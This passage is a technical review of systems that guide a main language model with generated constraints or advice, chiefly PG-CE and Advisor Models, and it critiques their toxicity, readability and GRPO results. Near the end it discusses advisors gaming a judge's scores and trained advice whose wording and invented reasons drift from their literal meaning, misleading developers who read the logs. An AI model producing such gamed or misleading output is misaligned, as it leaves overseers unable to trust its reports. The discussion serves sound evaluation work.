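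*CompanionSafe* (2026) describes a way to train a guard to recognize when a conversation becomes unsafe. For each unsafe conversation with an AI companion, the researchers found the first unsafe reply. They labeled the dialogue up to the previous reply "safe" and the dialogue including the unsafe reply "unsafe", and discarded the rest. The two training examples differ only by the last exchange, so the guard has to learn what changed there. The guard judges replies after the companion has written them. A constraint writer has to classify the conversation before the model replies, so its training examples would have to end with the user's message.

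### Whether a label is needed at all

Advisor Models does not label inputs, and its advisors still improved the main model's output on several tasks. But those tasks were about accuracy and personal taste, and every input got advice. Labels are more useful in a safety system, which can use them to leave plainly harmless inputs alone, alert a human in an emergency, and let a developer count the requests of each type.

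The case for classifying the input is weaker when it comes to writing the constraint itself. Like a constraint, a label computed from the input adds no information to it. The label may still help as an intermediate step, but a mistake in it can also carry over into the constraint. Canary and GuardAdvisor both generate the label before the text, so the text depends on the label. If Canary wrongly labels an input "casual", it writes no rule-of-thumb.

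Zhuang and Sun do not report a test of PG-CE without its label or the accuracy of their topic classifier. Even a high accuracy would need to be compared with a baseline, because about 80% of their dataset covers daily topics, so a classifier that always answered "daily topic" would be right on about 80% of similar data.

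## Constraints learned from templates for each type of request

PG-CE's constraint writer turns a label such as "professional topic" and the user's message into an instruction. It learned to do this from about 87,000 examples that GPT-4o wrote by filling in templates. Zhuang and Sun published the system in September 2025 with tests on toxicity and reading level. Several of the test figures are unreliable, although the results look favourable at first.

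### Where the training examples came from

The inputs come from public datasets. Alpaca-GPT4, a set of general instructions, and ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, cover everyday topics. ChatCounselor and MedDialog provide questions about mental and physical health, DISC-Law-SFT and Lawyer LLaMA provide questions about law, and FinTral provides questions about finance. PKU-SafeRLHF adds harmful instructions, and TrustGPT adds controversial topics such as race and gender.

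Zhuang and Sun removed samples with fewer than 10 or more than 500 words. If that limit applies to the user's message alone, it excludes their own example, "How to lose weight quickly?" They also removed near-duplicates, which they found by representing each text as a vector and measuring the angle between pairs of vectors. They don't give the similarity cut-off.

Zhuang and Sun measure how varied the data are with the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of examples of type i, but they report no value for it. H would be 2 bits if the four types were equally common, but it can't exceed 1.04 bits because 80% of the examples are daily topics. Zhuang and Sun chose this imbalance to resemble real use. It leaves about 17,400 examples for sensitive, rule-violating and professional inputs combined, where a constraint matters most for safety.

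### What the templates ask for

Besides life advice and politics, Zhuang and Sun describe five templates.

| Template | Tone or manner | What the answer should include | What it should avoid or add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure and entertainment | Relaxed or humorous | Cultural diversity, positive emotions | Avoid sensitive metaphors and group stereotypes |
| Personal development | Professional or encouraging | Methods and case studies | Avoid success slogans and excessive promises |
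| Discriminatory speech | Less emotionally charged | Historical background, understanding between cultures | None specified |
| Law | None specified | Relevant provisions and court interpretations, with a check that they are current | Add a notice that the answer is not legal advice |
| Finance | None specified | Data from regulators and licensed institutions, synchronised with the market in real time | Add investment warnings and limit claims about returns |

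The first two templates are mostly about style, which a fluent model can adjust. The law and finance templates also require facts. A language model without access to market data cannot supply real-time prices, and may make up a figure if a constraint requires one. The same could happen when a constraint requires the exact provision of a legal code. These templates need a main model that can look things up. The GPT-2 and Llama models in Zhuang and Sun's experiments had no tool for this.

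The paper describes no template for medicine, even though two of the datasets are about health, and no detailed one for sensitive topics.

### How GPT-4o's constraints became training data

GPT-4o wrote a constraint for each input from the matching template. Two other language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then independently scored the results for relevance, professionalism, language quality and safety. Zhuang and Sun kept the examples with a mean score above 0.75, which left about 87,053 input-constraint pairs. They round this to 90,000 elsewhere. They don't report how many examples failed, so we can't tell how strict the filter was.

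Averaging the scores can let a flawed constraint pass. If one model gives a constraint 1.0 and the other finds a real flaw and gives it 0.6, the constraint passes with 0.8. If the mean also covers the four criteria, a constraint with perfect scores on three of them and 0.2 on safety passes too. A minimum score for each criterion would have prevented this.

The two models also graded the constraints without access to the answers that a main model gave under them. A constraint can be relevant, well written and safe and still have no effect on the answer. PG-CE's constraint writer learns to imitate GPT-4o's constraints, so it gets no feedback during training on which wordings work on the main model. Asawa and colleagues' advisors instead learn from scores for the main model's output.

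### Training the constraint writer

Zhuang and Sun trained two constraint writers, one from GPT-2 (2019) and one from LLaMA-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. Each model learned to recognise the type of the input in the first stage of training and to write a constraint for that type in the second. They trained GPT-2 on six passes through the data and LLaMA-3-8B on three.

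The second stage trains this probability:

P(cₜ | c₍<ₜ₎, x, l) = softmax(Wₒhₜ + bₒ).

The left side is the probability of the next part of the constraint, cₜ, given the parts already written (c₍<ₜ₎), the user's input x and the label l. On the right, the model has combined c₍<ₜ₎, x and l into a list of numbers, hₜ. The trained weights Wₒ and bₒ turn hₜ into a score for every possible next part, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

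Suppose the input is the weight-loss question, the label is "daily topic", and the writer has produced "Topic: losing weight safely. Tone:". The word "friendly" should then have a high probability. Under the label "professional topic", "formal" might be more likely after the same words. The word the writer picks becomes part of c₍<ₜ₎ and influences the words that follow.

The equation describes the ordinary last step of a language model, which leaves some probability for continuations that break the format. Zhuang and Sun describe no rule that blocks these continuations, although they say that this design ensures a consistent format.

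### How the toxicity test works

The main test uses *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a benchmark of 100,000 passages from English web pages. The model receives the first half of a passage and continues it. Perspective API, a classifier run by Google's Jigsaw unit, gives each half-passage a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely it is to be toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or insulting.

Zhuang and Sun sampled 10,000 of these prompts and kept the 9,907 that had a score. They counted the 2,122 that scored at least 0.5 as toxic and the other 7,785 as non-toxic. The main model, GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), generated 25 continuations of 5 to 20 tokens for each prompt, nearly 250,000 in total.

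Perspective API is too slow for that many texts, so Zhuang and Sun used a classifier that imitates its scores. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had trained this kind of classifier in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, and it reached 94.87% accuracy on unseen texts. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will shut down on December 31, 2026, so anyone who repeats the test after that will also need such a classifier.

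Write sᵢⱼ for the toxicity score of continuation j to prompt i, and N for the number of prompts. The two toxicity metrics are

expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

toxicity probability = the share of prompts i for which maxⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5.

The first metric averages the worst score from each prompt. The second is the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, so a toxicity probability of 61.9% does not mean that 61.9% of the continuations were toxic. If every continuation had the same independent probability r of being toxic, the second metric would equal 1 − (1 − r)²⁵, and 61.9% would correspond to an r of 3.8%. Real prompts differ, and some almost always lead to toxic text, so the average share of toxic continuations must be higher than 3.8%. That average is more informative for a product because a user normally sees one answer, but Zhuang and Sun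 don't report it.

The test also measures fluency with perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log q(yᵢ | prompt, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)).

Here n is the number of tokens in the continuation, and q is the probability that another model gives to each of them. Leong and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of the main model, to compute q. A perplexity of 14 means that GPT-2 XL's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 14 equally likely tokens.

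Garbled text has a high perplexity, but so does sensible text that is unexpected. After a string of insults, the most predictable continuation is another insult, so a polite sentence gets a higher perplexity. Wang and Demberg (2024), in *RSA-Control*, argue that a system has to depart from the topic and style of such prompts to make the continuation less toxic. Some increase in perplexity can therefore mean that the method is working. Dull and repetitive text gets a low perplexity, so it can be mistaken for good text.

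### The methods PG-CE competes with

Zhuang and Sun compare PG-CE with several older ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One of these, DAPT (domain-adaptive pretraining), fine-tunes the main model on clean text. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that uses the least toxic 2% of a large web collection, about 150,000 documents. Perspective API, the same tool that the grading classifier imitates, selected these documents.

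*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) changes the main model's next-token probabilities at every step without changing its weights. It uses a smaller model trained to predict the next token as if the text were toxic or as if it were not. Comparing the two predictions gives the probability that a candidate token belongs to non-toxic text. Suppose the small model gives an insult a probability of 0.009 in toxic text and 0.001 in non-toxic text. If both kinds of text were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the insult belongs to non-toxic text is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.009) = 10%. GeDi raises this number to a power and multiplies the main model's probability for the insult by the result. It also removes some of the worst candidates, which a written constraint cannot do. With GPT-2 XL as the main model, GeDi increased the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds.

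DExperts uses two additional models, an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. The new probability of a token w is proportional to

P(w) · (P⁺(w) / P⁻(w))^α,

where P comes from the main model, P⁺ from the expert and P⁻ from the anti-expert. Liu and colleagues set α to 2. A word that the anti-expert considers nine times as likely as the expert does then loses a factor of 81, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. This needs access to the main model's probabilities but not to its weights. Liu and colleagues also applied DExperts to a small version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, which at the time returned the 100 most likely tokens.

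### What happened to toxicity and fluency

The table below combines PG-CE's reported results with those of the main competing methods, including one by Leong and colleagues that Zhuang and Sun left out of their comparison. Leong and colleagues' method runs the main model with a prefix introducing toxic text and again with a prefix introducing polite text, then shifts the model's internal activations away from the toxic direction. It needs no training and no second model.

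| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts, % | Perplexity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts, % | Perplexity, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large alone | 84.2 | 11.85 | 38.2 | 11.29 |
| DAPT | 57.0 | 22.47 | 18.9 | 19.72 |
| GeDi | 34.2 | 47.42 | 24.8 | 38.21 |
| DExperts | 42.2 | 33.59 or 13.59 | 10.0 | 32.55 or 12.55 |
| Leong and colleagues' method | 62.5 | 13.77 | 17.5 | 13.14 |
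| PG-CE | 61.9 | 14.01 | 21.2 | 12.31 |

On toxic prompts, PG-CE lowered the toxicity probability (the share of prompts that lead to at least one toxic continuation) from 84.2% to 61.9%, and perplexity rose by only 18%. GeDi lowered the toxicity probability to 34.2%, but perplexity quadrupled. Methods that change the main model's predictions more usually make the text less toxic but also less predictable, and PG-CE has only a small effect on both.

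DAPT has a lower toxicity probability than PG-CE on both toxic and non-toxic prompts. Zhuang and Sun nevertheless write that PG-CE controls toxicity better than the other fine-tuning methods on non-toxic prompts, which is true of expected maximum toxicity (0.304 for PG-CE and 0.331 for DAPT). The two metrics can rank methods differently because expected maximum toxicity averages the worst scores, while toxicity probability counts how many of them reach 0.5. A method with mostly very low scores and a few high ones can have the better average and the worse count. On toxic prompts, DAPT does better on both metrics, and PG-CE's remaining advantage is its lower perplexity.

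Leong and colleagues report perplexities for DExperts of 13.59 on toxic prompts and 12.55 on non-toxic ones, while Zhuang and Sun report 33.59 and 32.55, exactly 20 more in each case. Zhuang and Sun's rows for GPT-2, DAPT and GeDi match Leong and colleagues' table to the last digit, which would be unlikely if the results came from fresh random samples. In the rows for another method, some digits are swapped, with 13.20 appearing as 13.02 and 18.08 as 18.80. Zhuang and Sun almost certainly copied the baseline results from Leong and colleagues' table and made errors in doing so.

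The lower perplexities for DExperts also fit better with its original evaluation, in which Liu and colleagues measured an increase of about 27% over GPT-2. The higher figures would mean perplexity nearly tripled. If the lower figures are right, DExperts has less toxicity and slightly lower perplexity than PG-CE on toxic prompts, and only GeDi's results support Zhuang and Sun's argument that methods like DExperts sacrifice fluency. Their text also gives DExperts' toxicity probability on toxic prompts as 10.00%, which is its result on non-toxic prompts.

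PG-CE might look better to human readers than its scores suggest, as Leong and colleagues' method did, but Zhuang and Sun report no human evaluation. Leong and colleagues checked outputs by hand and found that the automatic classifier missed toxic text from GeDi and DExperts more often than from other methods. They suspect that the additional models in GeDi and DExperts had learned patterns similar to the classifier's. Three graduate students also compared 50 samples and judged the outputs of Leong and colleagues' method less toxic than those of DExperts in 18.8% of cases and more toxic in 9.4%, with ties in the rest. Yet the automatic toxicity probability was 62.5% for Leong and colleagues' method and 42.2% for DExperts.

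### Whether the constraints caused the drop

OpenAI trained GPT-2-large to predict how a text continues, not to follow instructions, so it would be surprising if a written constraint made it less toxic. Wang and Demberg tested a simple constraint on 1,199 strongly toxic prompts. When they told the model that the following sentences contained polite and respectful language, the share of toxic continuations rose from 51.9% to 58.4%. They attribute this to text on the web, where a claim that a text is non-toxic often comes just before something that readers could take as toxic.

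Somewhat larger models didn't respond well either. In *UniDetox* (2025), a fixed safety instruction had a limited effect on OPT-6.7B. It failed to make Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B less toxic and made their text less varied. Leong and colleagues cite earlier work in which only models with more than 22 billion parameters could avoid harmful outputs with just a positive prefix.

Fine-tuning GPT-2-large to use constraints would help explain PG-CE's result. Zhuang and Sun list PG-CE among the fine-tuning methods, but they don't say whether they trained GPT-2-large or how they gave it the constraint. If they did train it, some of the improvement may come from the training text, as it does with DAPT, and the constraint may have contributed little.

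The benchmark is also a poor match for the system. One of Leong and colleagues' example prompts is "I expected him to carry on in the article saying that I was", a piece of someone's story that contains no question and doesn't clearly fit any of PG-CE's four types. A constraint to use a friendly tone makes sense when the main model is replying to a user, but here the model has to finish the user's sentence.

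### The test on LLaMA-3-8B

A second toxicity test used a newer main model, LLaMA-3-8B, and 2,000 toxic prompts from the same benchmark. With PG-CE's constraints, the toxicity probability fell from 15% to 7% and the expected maximum toxicity from 0.25 to 0.15. Perplexity rose from 10.50 to 11.56, and the average output length grew from 14.9 to 25.7 tokens.

The refusal rate is uncertain because Zhuang and Sun report two conflicting sets of figures. It falls from 12% to 5% in their table but from 9.12% to 8.05% in their text. For 2,000 prompts, that would mean 140 fewer refusals by the table's figures and about 21 fewer by the text's. The 9.12% rate can't come from one output for each of 2,000 prompts, since that would require 182.4 refusals. Zhuang and Sun don't say how many continuations they generated per prompt in this test or how they recognised a refusal.

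The discrepancy between the table and the text matters because fewer refusals are the main selling point of PG-CE. The constraints more than halved refusals according to the table, but hardly changed them according to the text. Refusals fell in both versions, so the model did not become less toxic just by refusing more often. The outputs also became longer, which gave the model more opportunity to write something toxic. If the toxicity figures are correct, they are the best evidence in the paper that some form of guidance helped.

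But Zhuang and Sun compared PG-CE only with LLaMA-3-8B without any guidance. A single instruction for every input, such as "continue politely and do not refuse", might have achieved the same reduction. They don't say whether they used the base model or the version that Meta trained to follow instructions. The refusals suggest they used the latter, for which a fixed instruction would be an especially relevant comparison.

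### Reading level, and figures that match another system's

The last experiment asks whether PG-CE can adjust how difficult a text is. LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, summarised 11,490 news articles for primary-school students. The main metric was Flesch Reading Ease:

FRE = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

Zhuang and Sun report an increase from 53.57 to 79.58, where higher scores mean easier text. If sentence length stayed the same, this would require about 0.3 fewer syllables per word. The formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so a summary can score well and still be confusing. Three other readability metrics, which also use features such as letter counts and lists of familiar words, improved too.

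Overlap with the reference summaries fell from 34.63 to 24.97 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, and from 87.33 to 84.94 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning. The reference summaries are in newspaper language, so a summary for children will match them less well even if it is accurate. The children's summary may also leave things out. When Wang and Demberg asked people to rate summaries from a similar test on 20 articles, the easy versions scored about 3.6 out of 5 for informativeness and the ordinary ones 4.08, while ratings for faithfulness to the article hardly changed.

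However, there is strong reason to doubt that these are PG-CE's results. All six figures in its row, four readability scores and two overlap scores, match to two decimal places those that Wang and Demberg had published a year earlier for RSA-Control. RSA-Control steers each token by comparing the model's predictions under two opposite prompts and uses no constraint writer, so the two systems would not produce identical results. Zhuang and Sun cite Wang and Demberg for the experimental set-up but do not explain the match, which could be due to a mix-up in assembling the table.

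Their breakdown of toxicity by category has a similar problem. For non-toxic prompts, they report that PG-CE reduced severe toxicity to 1.80%, sexual content to 8.24%, threats to 1.56% and attacks on identity to 2.32%. RSA-Control's figures are 1.8%, 8.2%, 1.5% and 2.3%, although Wang and Demberg measured them on strongly toxic prompts. Only profanity differs clearly, at 7.16% for PG-CE and 17.1% for RSA-Control. The rows for unmodified GPT-2 also match almost exactly. Until someone explains these matches, neither the readability scores nor this breakdown can count as evidence for PG-CE.

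Even if the readability scores were PG-CE's own, they would be weaker evidence than the 26-point increase suggests. In Wang and Demberg's experiment, a fixed instruction to summarise for a primary-school student was enough alone to raise reading ease to 76.07, which accounts for 22.5 of the 26 points. It also kept a higher ROUGE-L of 28.59. Zhuang and Sun reused the neighbouring rows but left this one out, although they need the comparison with a static prompt to support their argument.

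One column, which has no counterpart in the older paper, gives GPT-4's ratings of the summaries for fluency, consistency and readability. PG-CE scored 92.56 points and the unguided model 82.57. Zhuang and Sun don't report the instructions GPT-4 received or how many summaries it rated, and the other figures in the row make it unclear which summaries these were.

### Comparisons that are missing

A fixed constraint is the most important missing baseline, because the whole case for a constraint writer depends on guidance written for each input working better than one good sentence in the system prompt. Without that baseline, the LLaMA-3-8B result suggests only that guidance can reduce toxicity.

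It is also unclear whether developers could drop the classification step, because the paper includes no test without the label. The paper doesn't report the classifier's accuracy either, so readers can't estimate how often a bad answer comes from the wrong template and how often it comes from a poor constraint based on the right one.

The paper does not measure adherence either. It reports whether the output was toxic, but not whether it had the requested tone, covered the key points or avoided what the constraint ruled out. Toxicity could have fallen just because several lines of mild text preceded a hostile prompt. Researchers could check this by giving each input a constraint written for a different input. If toxicity fell just as much, the content of the constraint would not be responsible.

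The experiments also don't test most of the templates. Zhuang and Sun collected questions on health, law and finance, but evaluated PG-CE on fragments of web text and news summaries. No experiment measures whether a legal answer cites the right provision, or whether someone who asks about losing weight gets safer and more useful advice.

An arXiv search for PG-CE's name returns only the original paper. The search could have missed citations, or replications under another name, but there is no known independent result to weigh against these problems. The newest main model in the paper dates from 2024. A more recent method for reducing toxicity needs no second model. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), a language model finds and rewrites its own toxic outputs, and the researchers then fine-tune it to prefer the rewritten versions. A fair test of PG-CE today would compare it with that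 kind of training and with a fixed instruction, on a main model that follows instructions well.

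## Constraint writers trained by reinforcement learning

PG-CE's constraint writer learned to imitate GPT-4o's constraints, whether or not they changed the main model's answers. Advisor Models, which Asawa and colleagues released in October 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, instead trains the advisor using scores for the main model's answers. The advisor writes advice, the main model answers with that advice in its prompt, and the answer's score determines whether similar advice becomes more likely. This method requires someone to define the score, but it doesn't require examples of good advice.

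### One training step

In one of the tasks, five named users each want reviews of a particular length, and neither model knows the lengths at the start. When a user wants P words and the review has L words, the reward is

reward = 1 / (1 + |L − P| / P),

which equals 1 for an exact match. One user, Matei, wants ten words. Suppose the request is for a review of *Frankenstein*. The advisor writes several pieces of advice for this one request, and they differ because a language model picks its tokens partly at random. The main model writes one review for each piece of advice, and a program counts the words.

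The training algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve maths problems. GRPO compares each reward rᵢ with the other rewards for the same request:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Aᵢ is called the advantage. The table shows an invented group of four.

| Advice | Words in the review | Reward | Advantage |
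|---|---|---|---|
| Write about ten words | 10 | 1.00 | +1.57 |
| Write two short sentences | 20 | 0.50 | +0.11 |
| Keep it brief | 40 | 0.25 | −0.62 |
| Discuss the themes in detail | 100 | 0.10 | −1.06 |

The mean reward is 0.46 and the standard deviation is 0.34. GRPO changes the advisor's weights so that the first two pieces of advice become more likely and the last two less likely. "Write two short sentences" becomes slightly more likely, even though its review was twice as long as Matei wanted, because its reward was above the group average. Later in training, when most advice leads to reviews of about ten words, the same advice would earn a below-average reward and become less likely.

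Every token in a piece of advice gets the same advantage. For each token, GRPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where ρ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability when the advisor wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a token in the best advice brings no further benefit once its probability has risen by 20%, so one lucky sample can't change the advisor much in a single step. GRPO also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, which is usually the model before training.

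None of this requires access to the main model's weights, because the main model only receives and returns text.

The advisor learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal, because every advantage is then zero. This happens often when the reward is simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the main model is right 95% of the time whatever the advice, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain only correct answers (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Problems the main model never solves are equally useless, and Asawa and colleagues removed them from the training data for one of their tasks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than older methods because the advantage depends entirely on comparisons within the group.

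The main model's answers vary by chance, so good advice can lead to a bad answer, and GRPO then makes that advice less likely. Averaging the rewards of several answers to the same advice would reduce this noise, but Asawa and colleagues found it too expensive. Even with one answer per piece of advice, 20 passes through 200 examples, with eight pieces of advice per example in each pass, require 32,000 calls to the main model. They estimate that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, so they trained the advisors with cheap main models and then tested them on expensive ones.

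### When the advisor speaks

In the basic two-step version, the advisor reads the request and writes advice, and then the main model answers. In the three-step version, the main model drafts an answer, the advisor comments on it, and the main model revises it. Checking a draft is easier than giving advice from nothing, and Asawa and colleagues report that the advisor learned more effectively this way on their tax task. The extra step doubles the number of calls to the main model when the system is in use, although developers can generate the drafts for training once and reuse them.

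The multi-turn version is for agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions such as opening files and running commands. In the coding experiment, the main model took five actions, the advisor read what had happened and wrote new advice, and the main model continued. Longer intervals between rounds of advice reduce the compute needed for training but give the advisor less influence.

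Asawa and colleagues also considered letting the main model decide when to request advice. In practice, it rarely did, even though this should be the most efficient arrangement because the model could request advice only when it needed help. A safety system that relied on the main model to request guidance might have the same problem.

### Learning what each user wants

The experiments on style used GPT-4o mini as the main model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the advisor. The five users' preferred review lengths ranged from 10 to 1,000 words, and their preferred reading levels ranged from elementary-school to professorial. GPT-5 mini judged whether a review matched the preferred reading level. For worked maths solutions, a student either liked or disliked questions addressed to the reader, and either liked or disliked seeing several methods. GPT-4.1 mini judged the solutions,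 which earned 1 for meeting both preferences, 0.4 for one and 0 for neither.

After training, the average reward for length was 0.94, which means that reviews missed the target length by at least 6% on average. The reading level was right in 99.6% of reviews. The maths solutions had an average reward of 0.948. If none of them missed both preferences, about 91% met both.

These results beat the static prompt that listed every user's preferences. They also beat GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a static prompt after a language model examines earlier attempts. GEPA barely improved on the unguided model, although Asawa and colleagues gave it as many reward scores as the advisor received and checked the set-up with GEPA's developers.

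A trained advisor still outperformed a complete list of preferences when there were more users. With 100 users, GPT-4o mini scored 0.62 on review length alone, 0.63 with the full list in its prompt and 0.85 with a trained advisor. But the model doesn't need to search a list of 100 names and numbers, since ordinary software could look up the user's line and insert only that. Asawa and colleagues don't report a comparison with this kind of lookup, which would show whether the advisor's phrasing matters or only its selection of the relevant preference.

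The five-user experiment also needed more feedback than any customer would give. With groups of eight, it took 3,600 scored reviews per user to learn one number for each. Most customers could instead state the length they want. The method makes more sense when a program can score the answers, or when a judge model can apply a standard that is hard to put into one instruction.

The advisor's prompt also gave it a hint by asking it to think carefully about length. Without this hint, the reward after five passes through the data was 0.749 instead of 0.941, but it reached 0.941 after 20 passes. So the advisor can discover which attribute matters without the hint, but it takes longer.

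When Asawa and colleagues used the advisors with GPT-5 without further training, GPT-5's rewards rose from 40–60% of the maximum to at least 85%. An advisor trained with GPT-4o mini also raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's length reward from 0.433 to 0.836, though the reviews still missed the target length by about 20% or more.

### Taxes, code and a language with one textbook

In the tax task, the main model calculates the amount a person owes or is refunded from their financial details and the filing instructions. The problems come from the easiest level of the RuleArena benchmark, with 75 for training and 25 for testing. An untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy, but after training, the advisor raised it 12 percentage points above that of the unaided model. The same trained advisor raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%, a gain of 18.4 percentage points. The 27.4% improvement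 reported in the paper's abstract is the relative gain.

All the accuracies reported for this task match whole numbers of correct answers out of 125, so they are probably averages over five runs of the 25 problems. The 95% margin of error on GPT-5.2's 67.2% is about 8 points if all 125 answers are independent, and about 18 if each run succeeds and fails on the same problems. The same problems were used with and without advice, so the comparison is more precise than these margins suggest. Even so, 25 easy tax problems are limited evidence for claims about complex rules.

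The coding task rewards agents for fixing software bugs in fewer steps. An unsolved bug earns 0, and a solved one earns

0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps) / 40.

Solving a bug in 20 steps earns a reward of 0.75, and solving it in 10 earns 0.875, so saving ten steps is worth much less than solving the bug at all. The results reflect this.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Bugs solved, % | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
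| Alone | 61.2 | 19.1 |
| With an untrained advisor | 52.6 | 13.7 |
| With a trained advisor | 61.2 | 14.4 |

The untrained advisor made the agent faster, but the agent fixed fewer bugs. Training the advisor restored the success rate and kept most of the speed gain. Simply telling the agent to be efficient made no significant difference.

The advisor reduced the average steps of Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, from 31.7 to 26.3, or 17%. The abstract gives this reduction as 24.6%, which matches Gemini 2.5 Flash's drop from 19.1 to 14.4, so it seems to report the smaller model's result for the larger one.

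In the third task, the main model translates Kalamang, a language with very little written material, into English. The score, chrF, measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with the correct one. A trained advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8, compared with 51.6 for a human expert. The same advisor raised GPT-5's score only from 46.2 to 47.8, because GPT-5 already translated better without help. A constraint writer trained today may likewise improve the next main model only slightly.

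### Where the method stops helping

An advisor adds little on material that the main model already knows well, such as the MATH-500 maths problems, where it produced no gain. It also helps less than training the main model directly, which is possible when the weights are available. Asawa and colleagues compared the two approaches on Kalamang, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the main model. The main model scored 31.17 without training, 38.98 with a trained advisor and 42.38 after direct reinforcement learning. The advisor achieved about 70% of the gain from direct training, although it had only 3 billion parameters. Both scores were still rising when training ended, so longer training could widen or narrow the gap.

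Leaving the main model's weights unchanged protects its other abilities. Advisors trained on review length or on the style of maths solutions did not lower the main model's accuracy on MATH-500. That test shows only that irrelevant advice did little harm. Advice can still be harmful, as the untrained tax advisor's was.

None of the tasks rewards caution or penalises harmful content. To train a safety advisor this way, a developer would need to score whether an answer to a medical question was careful enough, which is much harder than counting words. The advisor would learn to produce whatever the judge model scored highly, even when the score was wrong. Huang and colleagues also use reinforcement learning for their guardian, but their reward scores the advice rather than the main model's final answer.

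### Earlier trained prompt writers

Training a small model to write text for a large one predates Advisor Models. Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting*, trained small T5 models to write hints for ChatGPT. For news summaries, the hint was a list of keywords. The small model first learned from keywords found in human-written summaries. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it when ChatGPT's summary overlapped more with the human one. With 4,000 training articles, ChatGPT's overlap scores rose by 4% to 13%. On a dialogue task, hints learned from 80 conversations raised a combined score by up to 41.4%.

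The small model also received a reward for the keywords themselves, gaining 1 point for each keyword that appeared in the human summary and losing 0.2 for each one that didn't. This reward favored correct keywords over strings that merely happened to improve ChatGPT's output. Advisor Models has no comparable reward for the advice itself.

*Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained a prompt rewriter without reinforcement learning. The training data came from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people or AI judges had preferred. ChatGPT compared the two answers and rewrote the prompt to ask for the qualities of the better one. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model then learned to rewrite prompts from about 14,000 of these examples. GPT-4 compared answers to the rewritten prompts with answers to the originals, including its own answers. The rewritten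 prompts won more often than they lost, by 22 percentage points on average for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 10 for GPT-4. The rewriter replaces the user's prompt instead of adding a separate constraint, so if it misunderstands a request, the main model can't check the original.

Advisor Models is most similar to *Matryoshka* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). *Matryoshka* uses a controller, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, to guide a main model by breaking a problem into parts, drafting a plan or summarising a user's history. The controller first learns to imitate guidance from GPT-4. *Matryoshka* then trains it with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of guidance texts, one that led the main model to a right answer and one that led it to a wrong answer. DPO raises the probability of the better text in each pair relative to the worse one.

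With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the main model, this training raised the success rate on 134 simulated household tasks from 81.3% to 95.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it raised the score only from 89.6% to 91.1%, and with GPT-4o mini that gain shrank to 0.2 points. Asawa and colleagues found the same pattern with a capable model on familiar problems.

Advisor Models drops the first stage of expert examples and lets the advisor write in any format. *RLPE* (October 2026) also trains an advisor by reinforcement learning, but this advisor studies records of a model's behaviour and writes a prompt template into which each question is inserted. The method therefore automates the writing of a static prompt. Learning general rules from experience is hard. *From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (2026) found that agents could use good written rules, but that rules derived from their own past attempts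 did not reliably beat a fixed prompt.

### Whether optimised advice can be taken literally

Reinforcement learning rewards advice for its effect on the main model, so the wording could drift from its ordinary meaning as long as the main model's responses still scored well. A developer who read the logs would then misunderstand what the system was doing.

The examples printed in Advisor Models are mostly reassuring. After training, the advice is more specific and easy to check. For a user named Matei, the untrained advisor invented a preference and recommended 500 to 600 words, while the trained advisor recommended "about 8-10 words". For another user, Alex, the recommendation changed from three or four sentences to the correct 1,000 words. In the coding task, a general four-step plan became a single search command.

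But the numbers in the advice need not equal the user's preference. Matei wants ten words, and the advice specified 8 to 10, possibly because GPT-4o mini tends to write slightly more than instructed and the advisor learned to compensate. That would fit Asawa and colleagues' view that the advisors had adapted to GPT-4o mini. A model that followed the advice exactly could then write too little. Similarly, if a main model tends to weaken safety warnings, an advisor might learn to specify much stronger ones than anybody wants, and a main model that follows advice more strictly would write them that way.

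The reasons given in the advice are even less reliable than the instructions. The trained advisor's output attributes Alex's 1,000 words to a preference for detailed analysis, but the experiment defined Alex only by the number of words. The reward depended on length alone, so nothing in training corrected the invented explanation. GRPO also makes the explanation more likely, because it gives every token in successful advice the same credit.

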